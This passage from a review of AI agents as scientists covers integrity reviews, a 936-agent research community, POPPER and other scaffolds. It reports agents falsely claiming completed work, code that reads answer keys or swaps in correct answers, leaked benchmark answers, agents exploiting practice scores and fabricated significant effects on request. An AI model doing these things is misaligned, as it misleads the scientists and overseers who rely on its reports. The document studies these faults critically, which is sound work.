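0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%.

Many failures on the other criteria also had little to do with science. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agents did not provide adequate versions of required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. When the team required only 90% of the items in each group, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review in 13 of 15 projects and met the scientist's standard in four. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met that standard in three. The agents still fell short on most projects, but they were closer to the standard than "none of 135" suggests.

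Limited budgets could explain the agents' faults more plausibly in AutoResearchEval than in *Into the Unknown*. Runs in AutoResearchEval had fixed limits on time and text, and Fei and colleagues did not check whether faults became more common as these ran out. *Into the Unknown* had no time limit, and the software restarted agents up to five times if they judged their work incomplete. GPT-6 Astra still finished in a median of 1.3 hours. An agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones, although harder projects may have taken longer and hidden a benefit from the extra time.

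None of the three studies had reviewers grade human and AI papers together without knowing which was which. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The main researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Human papers would also fail some checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study of about 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Nobody has put human projects through the integrity review in *Into the Unknown*, so we don't know how many would pass.

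Newer models have improved unevenly. Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the study of unpublished questions, passed 65% of the integrity items in *Into the Unknown*, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%. False claims of completed work appeared in two papers, down from nine. The pass rate on the items for completeness and the scientist's standard rose from 60% to 80%. The gain in honesty may be smaller than it looks, because the judge examined only a few numbers in each paper. A program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues that matches numbers to their sources confirmed only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% in GPT-6 Astra's. The program misses about two thirds of the numbers that have a source, and it covered only eight papers by Opus 5.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the difference suggests that a paper by Opus 5.5 can pass the review even when many of its less prominent numbers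 are hard to trace.

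## When 936 agents checked each other's work

In the projects that experts judged, agents often noted a flaw in their own experiment but didn't fix it. Some agents did better in a community where others could open their files. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv, describes a community of 936 agents over twelve weeks ending in November 2026. The agents posted studies, checked one another's claims and corrected some of their own. The preprint contains the best evidence so far that agents can test hypotheses well, although most research lacks the conditions that made this possible.

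The agents in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) belonged to 35 laboratories run by people. The human operators provided hardware and budgets and chose the research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents posted 936 studies, with code and data, on a shared preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they had opened themselves. In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as editor.

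The topics included solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to Blizovsky (2026) in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*. But in most experiments, agents trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

### Corrections, negative results and a ledger

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the studies came out, often within hours of announcing a result. They made 32 corrections in all. This is encouraging, because single agents in the study of eight scientific domains seldom revised a hypothesis. But the count does not show how many errors remained, since the other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may have missed their mistakes.

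Agents also published many negative results. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. By contrast, when Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for a compelling finding, it nearly always reported a significant effect in data that contained none. The two settings differ in many ways, but the agents' incentives are one likely reason for the different results. Maier counts the treatment of negative results among the habits that appeared without being imposed, but agents cited negative results as often as positive ones only after both earned the same credit. The habit may therefore depend on the credit rule.

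The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. If a paper reports an accuracy of 73%, a reader can use the ledger to find and open the file containing that number. The ledger addresses one of the most common faults in *Into the Unknown*, reported numbers that contradicted the records. Agents also audited finished studies by recomputing the main findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

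That perfect record doesn't show that the experiments were sound. Recomputing a result from saved output is a good test of whether the agent calculated and copied it correctly. But if the experiment lacked a control, or the test answers had leaked into it, recomputing gives the same misleading number. To find such faults, someone has to examine how the code produced the output.

### From a 91.7% score to a withdrawn paper

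The journal's referees read only the text of each paper. They were cheap, with 1,408 reviews costing $52.65 in total, or about four cents each. When the credit to pay for them ran out for a while, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it had found a mismatch between code and claim in all three:

- In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
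- In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- In the last, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Each of these experiments could have produced a good score even if the method did not work.

A hundred seconds after the editor issued a warning, another agent audited its own submission, which reported 91.7% accuracy, and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

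With the leaked answers, a high score was likely whether or not the method worked, so the original experiment barely tested it. Without the leak, the score could have been high or low. The agent had seen a criticism of other papers and applied it to its own, and lost its result by doing so. However, this is a single episode, and the agent ran the audit only after the warning. The 64.6% result was not significant, so this experiment could not establish that the method works, though the method may still work.

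### Why running the code matters

A small comparison shows how little the text-only referees could tell from a paper. They reviewed 16 drafts with a flaw and corrected versions of the same drafts. They caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but raised the identical objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones. The likelihood ratio of an objection is therefore

(11 / 16) / (10 / 16) = 1.1.

If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection raises the probability that a particular draft is flawed from 50% to only 52%. The corrected versions stated the limitation, and the referees objected to it again. The agent editor said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The ratio is uncertain because there were only 16 pairs, but the older model that Luo and colleagues used as an auditor also did little better than guessing when it saw only the papers.

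A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies.

| The referee's criticism | Scripts run | Overturned the study's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Suppose a referee writes that a method's gain comes entirely from a few unusually easy problems. This is a judgment that sounds plausible whether or not it is true, and the author can give an equally plausible reply. A script can test it by removing the easy problems and recalculating the gain, which should vanish if the referee is right and remain if the author is. About half of the major criticisms were not fatal, and a fifth of the minor ones should not have been ignored.

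The scripts tested only criticisms that a referee had already raised, so these figures omit flaws that nobody suspected and do not measure how many flaws a reviewer finds by running code. A mistake in a script could also overturn a sound conclusion. Several criticisms may concern the same study, so some of the 101 overturned conclusions may be counted more than once.

Adding more referees may not help much if they run on the same model. The text-only referees missed the flaw in 5 of the 16 flawed drafts, or 31%. Three referees who made mistakes independently would all miss a flaw only about 3% of the time (0.31³), but three with exactly the same blind spots would all miss it 31% of the time. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families did share blind spots. MoltJournal, a similar server described in *No. 036* (Torres,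 2026), draws its reviewers from different model families where possible. Running code also reduces the problem, because a program's output does not depend on what the reviewer believes. But the reviewer still chooses what to run, and reviewers with the same blind spot may all fail to think of the right script.

### Good numbers, poor conclusions

The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. This inference is wrong because small experiments often miss real effects. The error looks more like a gap in understanding than an attempt to please the user, since it makes a disappointing result sound more definite.

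In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A service returns these errors when it receives too many requests. The agents had not ruled out an equipment failure, although any prediction relies on the auxiliary assumption that the equipment works.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. The claim is based on a blinded comparison of 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the agents' studies higher on a ten-point scale, by 2.01 points for experimental rigour and 2.08 for keeping claims in line with the evidence.

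There are good reasons to doubt those scores. The two models read only the text, and the study found text-only judges unreliable. All 21 configurations it checked failed a simple test using text with scrambled words. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of submissions, which is hard to reconcile with well-calibrated claims, although its referees also objected to corrected papers. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

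### Few new ideas

In the same comparison, the agents' studies scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their co-authors found a much larger gap within one field, continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. They compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves.

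Conferences select papers for novelty and success, but nobody selected the agent studies that way, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The agents' willingness to publish negative results also lowers their share of successful solutions. Still, a shortage of ideas can limit testing. A researcher must think of a rival hypothesis before running a test that can distinguish between the two, and coming up with hypotheses was much of the difficulty in the number games. Working together did not clearly help. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring alternatives.

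The operators also chose the topics, so the study says little about whether agents can recognise which questions are worth testing.

### Anthropic's enzyme finding

Rerunning code takes minutes, but testing what an enzyme does requires a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery in molecular biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, presents the evidence. The agents found a group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes' genes sit next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a tool for editing genes.

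*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. They received one brief and worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

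The finding came from a side investigation, in which an agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The comparison was a real test of whether the system was new, because a match would have refuted the claim. The literature search was a weaker test, because it would have missed any unpublished discovery of the pattern.

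That may be what happened. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already discovered the pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had been studying these enzymes for four years. Mestre had also discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies this.

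Two findings support the idea that the repeats have a function. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the virus's repeats are copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Either check could have counted against the idea, because DNA with no function might have produced no RNA.

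Human scientists did all the laboratory work. The agents searched the data, screened candidates and put together hypotheses, according to China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). The agents did only this exploratory analysis, so the laboratory results support their finding but are not evidence that agents can design an experiment or choose its controls.

Biologists disagree about how much that exploration is worth. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biological discovery. Another biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the short RNAs direct the enzyme, but they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. They could test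 this by checking whether the enzyme copies the RNAs, with a disabled version as the control.

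## Requiring agents to follow a testing procedure

Agents often follow rules of sound testing only after someone reminds them. One added sentence made them account for every analysis they had tried, and an editor's warning led one agent to audit its own experiment. Several researchers have therefore built such rules into the scaffold. The clearest gains came where ordinary software controlled what the agent could see and determined when the evidence was strong enough. Forms that the agent fills in by itself have helped less.

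### POPPER: adding up several tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a scaffold named after the philosopher Karl Popper. A user supplies datasets and a hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. One agent works out a consequence of the hypothesis that the data could reveal and designs a test for it. A relevance checker, also a language model, rejects tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. A second agent writes the code for the test, runs it and reports a p-value. The agents repeat this until the combined evidence is strong enough or they have used up their tests.

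Deciding after each test whether to run another would normally invalidate the p-values. An agent that runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 23% chance of a false positive. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect.

An e-value works like the payout of a bet against "no effect". Suppose you start with $1 and stake everything you have on each test. If there is no effect, the bets are at best fair, so your chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If three tests multiply your money by 2.5, 3 and 2.9, you have

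2.5 × 3 × 2.9 = 21.75.

This passes the threshold of 20, so you can reject "no effect" with an error rate of at most 5%. You may stop as soon as you pass the threshold, because the 5% limit holds no matter when you stop.

POPPER calculates the e-value as κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. Its published example fits κ = 0.5, which gives

e = 0.5 / √p.

The three e-values above then correspond to p-values of about 0.040, 0.028 and 0.030. A test that finds nothing, with a p-value of 1, has an e-value of 0.5 and so halves the accumulated evidence. The drawback of this flexibility is that a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20.

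In the ZAP70 example, the threshold was 10, for an error rate of 10%. The first test looked for physical contact between ZAP70 and proteins related to interleukin-2, found none, and lowered the evidence to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70 and related genes are active in the same tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised it to 2.67. The agents could not complete the third. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047) and brought the total to 30.78. (Multiplying the three e-values gives about 61. The lower figure is what results if the failed test counts as a p-value of 1.)

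Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that there is no effect, as ordinary significance tests do, rather than the user's hypothesis. If it fails to refute the null hypothesis, the user's hypothesis counts as unvalidated, and the user can propose it again.

### What the guarantee assumes

The error rate holds only under three conditions. First, if the main null hypothesis is true, every null hypothesis the agents test must also be true. Second, each p-value must be valid, and the agents must choose each test without having seen the data it will use. POPPER helps ensure this by showing the agent that designs the tests only the names and descriptions of the data columns. Third, the decision to stop testing may depend only on data already used.

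To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of each dataset, which removes any real relationship between them. They set the limit for false positives at 10%. Power is the share of true hypotheses that a method validates. The table covers a set of hypotheses about interleukin-2 and DiscoveryBench, a collection of published findings from several fields. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless the table names another.

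| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent without POPPER | 8% | 0% | 38% | 1% |
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 64% | 58% |
| POPPER, older method of combining p-values | 31% | 26% | 74% | 80% |
| POPPER, no relevance checker | 13% | 34% | 61% | 90% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 78% | 84% | 84% |
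| POPPER with o1 | 9% | 3% | 65% | 34% |

The e-values clearly helped, because Fisher's older method let through about three times as many false positives. But they could not compensate for a weak model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. All these models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but POPPER depends on the model's judgement by design.

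The first condition is the hardest to meet. In the ZAP70 example, tissues with many immune cells may show high activity of both ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes, even if neither affects the other. The test could therefore reject its own null hypothesis even when the main null hypothesis was true. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and judged that 77% followed closely enough from the hypothesis, while the relevance checker passed 85%.

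Since shuffling also removes misleading relationships, the 8% shows only how often chance fools POPPER. Confounds in real data may fool it more often.

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks and took nearly ten times as long. These tasks included only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference.

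Even a 10% error rate does not mean that 90% of validated hypotheses are true. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the interleukin-2 rates imply that

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.082) ≈ 44%

of the validated ones are true. Agents can generate hypotheses by the thousand, so this matters more for them than for a biologist who tests one idea a year.

### The Little Scientist: removing the parts one at a time

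POPPER controls errors, but it doesn't show whether the steps of the scientific method help an agent make discoveries. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a scaffold based on those steps and then removed parts of it. The agent's task was to write a program that finds the short DNA pattern a given protein binds to. A good program gives real binding sites higher scores than decoy sequences.

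In each round, the agent had to complete a worksheet. Before writing code, it stated a hypothesis, the mechanism, the range it expected the score to fall in, and what would prove the hypothesis wrong. In the next round, it compared the prediction with the result and explained any difference. For example, it might note that it had expected a change to raise the score for one protein by 0.01 to 0.02, but that the score had fallen by 0.03 because the program penalised long patterns. The agent also kept a notebook of causes. When progress stalled, a second agent without that history suggested a new way of seeing the problem.

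The first search produced a program that scored 0.842 on 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a widely used program. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smith then preregistered an experiment to find out why the search had worked. Smith ran each version of the scaffold ten times with the same model, GLM-4.7, and each run had 15 scored rounds. As a control, Smith collected about 200 single attempts by fresh agents and calculated the expected best score among 15 of them.

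| Version | Average practice score after 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full procedure without comparing predictions with results | 0.854 |
| No procedure, but with files for keeping records | 0.850 |
| Full procedure without the notebook of causes | 0.849 |
| No procedure | 0.846 |
| *Best of 15 fresh attempts* | 0.846 |
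| Full procedure without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full procedure, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 |
| No procedure, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 |
| Full procedure with a strictly enforced worksheet | 0.807 |
| Full procedure | 0.794 |

The full procedure scored worse than starting afresh 15 times and used about seven times as many tokens. Removing any one part raised the score. It is uncertain which parts hurt most, because ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more. Each removal was also compared with the same runs of the full procedure, so if those runs scored low by chance, every part would look harmful. Detailed feedback on each protein seemed to help agents without the procedure (0.846 against 0.811) but not those with it. No version removed only the second agent, so its contribution is unknown.

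The agent's predictions were poor, with the score falling inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version. Most misses were too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve during a run, even though most versions required the agent to explain each miss. The agent evidently did not learn how its changes would work by filling in the worksheet.

The minimal prompt's lead did not hold when Smith tested the programs on 53 proteins with decoys from the real genome. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874, and the best fresh attempt 0.876. Some agents had learned to exploit the practice score. In the run that reached the highest practice score, the score on the 53 proteins rose to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

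Smith concludes that research by agents consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model learned in training. That is a lot to infer from one older model and one task. The task also used an outside scoring program, which rejected bad programs whatever the agent believed about them. A program can score well even if the hypothesis behind it is wrong. Predictions and explanations should matter more when the aim is to find out why something happens, but this experiment did not test that.

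### A register of hypotheses and beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which is meant for such questions. For each compound in a family, agents studied which crystal structure is most stable under a fixed computer model of atomic forces, and why. They had to enter every hypothesis in a permanent register, with their estimate of the probability that it was true.

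The software lets the agent change a hypothesis's probability only when the agent attaches evidence and, for calculations, certifies that the result is trustworthy. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can refine or merge hypotheses only after attaching evidence to them or reaching a verdict on them.

The register shows agents giving up plausible ideas. In one project, an agent proposed a textbook explanation for how atoms arrange themselves, gave it a probability of 0.50, and lowered this to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which ended at 0.18. The comparison with the agent that planned its work and never updated its beliefs is biased toward the protocol. Under the protocol, attaching evidence that changed a probability was automatically counted as a change of belief, while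 a language model had to look for such changes in the other agent's text. The comparison also did not assess whether either agent's conclusions were correct.

Stronger models made more use of the register. The table gives averages over three runs on the same task.

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Longest chain of refinements and mergers | Hypotheses left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | none |
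| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | none in two runs, all in the third |

In its third run, GPT-4.1 did calculations but never attached the results to a hypothesis. An agent therefore needs some of the ability that a register is supposed to provide before it can use one well.

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates. One hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a piece of evidence and counted as refuted. By Bayes' theorem, that drop is correct only if the result was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. The agent never had to state those two likelihoods, so a reader cannot check whether the result justified the drop. Merged hypotheses started at an average of 0.81, above the threshold for "supported", and no hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses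 well or may not have tested them severely enough. Requiring it to write down the likelihood of each possible result before the experiment would help distinguish these explanations.

### Albert: separate roles for separate steps

A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe one such scaffold, Albert, which they built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. An explorer agent makes the first observations. A theorist proposes competing hypotheses with experiments to test them, a director picks one, and a technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. A chronicler summarises old records when they become too long.

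Albert had up to 24 hours to discover the laws of five invented worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. With GPT-5.5, it found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one rule of the cause-and-effect world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule of the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and every model missed some of the same rules.

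These results are the best of three runs, and the benchmark does not penalize false rules. An agent that reported three true rules and two invented ones would score as well as one that reported only the three true ones, so the benchmark does not show whether Albert tested its rules properly. There was also no version without the separate roles, so the results do not show whether the roles helped. Newer models scored much higher in the same scaffold, but this shows only that the model matters.

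Rowstron and Chadha did vary the scaffold on another task, in which agents had to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients with few experiments. Every experiment after the fifteenth lowered the score. Letting agents write code or keep advice from earlier runs helped little on average. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

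### Attacking a finished claim

Most data analysis can't be scored against an invented world with known rules. Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard for claims that agents draw from existing data. Anyone who publishes such a claim should also publish their best attempt to refute it, for example by testing for confounding, biased selection or measurement error. Journals would require code that runs, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but an agent can produce both the analysis and the checks with little effort.

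To show the need for this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that having 10 more units of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855).

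The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent chose a less precise analysis, and its 95% confidence interval for 10 units runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate.

An agent told to break a claim can do the same, so the proposal has this problem too. Suppose an effect is real and each check has an 80% chance of finding it significant. If the claim has to pass ten independent checks, it will pass them all only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. To test the claim fairly, the agent therefore has to specify in advance what result would count against it, and use a check precise enough to detect the effect if it exists. Fa and Culjak did not test their standard. They also point out that POPPER, their example of a working system, only reanalyses existing data, so it cannot run the new experiment that would settle a question.

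### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Another way to restrain an analyst is to require a fixed plan before the deciding result is available. Ordinary preregistration does not ensure this when a language model produces the data, for instance by sorting texts into categories. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests committing to the prompt, the settings and the analysis, and running them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

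The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time.

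Of the hacks that worked on one model, 17 of 23 (73.9%) failed on the next model for the reviews, and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. Real effects that the researchers added to the diary data were about as easy to detect with the next model as with the same one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

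Chance probably explains much of the diary result. If every answer were a coin toss, a combination would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so 69% of such "hacks" would disappear on the next model. In the published results, about 24% of all the diary combinations reached the threshold, and those that had worked on one model reached it only slightly more often on the next, at 27%. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level needed for significance in a conventional test of 100 answers.

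This weakens the claim that deliberate manipulation fails to transfer, but the protocol also helps against lucky results. The commitment is essential because four of the six models released after the preregistration still allowed at least one hack, so a researcher who only waited for a newer model could search again. The protocol would not have helped with the simulated job programme, where the data already existed and the agents chose among analyses. In that case, the researcher needs new data or a correction such as the replay test.

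### Following a procedure and understanding it

In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the choice between two minimal scaffolds explained only 1.5% of the variation in agents' success. The Little Scientist fits that finding, but POPPER does not. With the same model, it raised the power on the interleukin-2 hypotheses from 1% to 58% while keeping false positives below 10%. Neither of the two minimal scaffolds restricted what an agent could conclude from its data. A procedure that restricts those conclusions can change how often the agent is wrong, even if the agent reasons no better.

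A completed form is weak evidence of understanding, because the protocol's software accepts a verdict only with a recorded probability. Any agent that reaches a verdict will have recorded one, whether or not it knows why. The form's content is better evidence. An agent that understood its own changes should predict their results better as it learns, but GLM-4.7's predictions did not improve. Researchers could also remove the form after a few projects and see whether the agent still states what would prove it wrong. The models trained to think in opposites on number puzzles passed a similar test, though only some of them kept the benefit on other tasks.

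For someone who wants a shortlist of genes to study, reliable conclusions may be enough. An agent's lack of understanding becomes a problem when an assumption of the procedure fails. With a confound like the one in the ZAP70 example, POPPER will calculate the p-value and e-value correctly but may still validate a false hypothesis. POPPER again relies on a language model to notice that the test does not follow from the hypothesis.

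Researchers could measure how often a confound gets past the relevance checker by running POPPER, with the real, unshuffled data, on genes that had no effect on interleukin-2. These genes could come from the same laboratory screen that Huang and colleagues used for their true hypotheses, which switched genes off or on and recorded the effect on interleukin-2.
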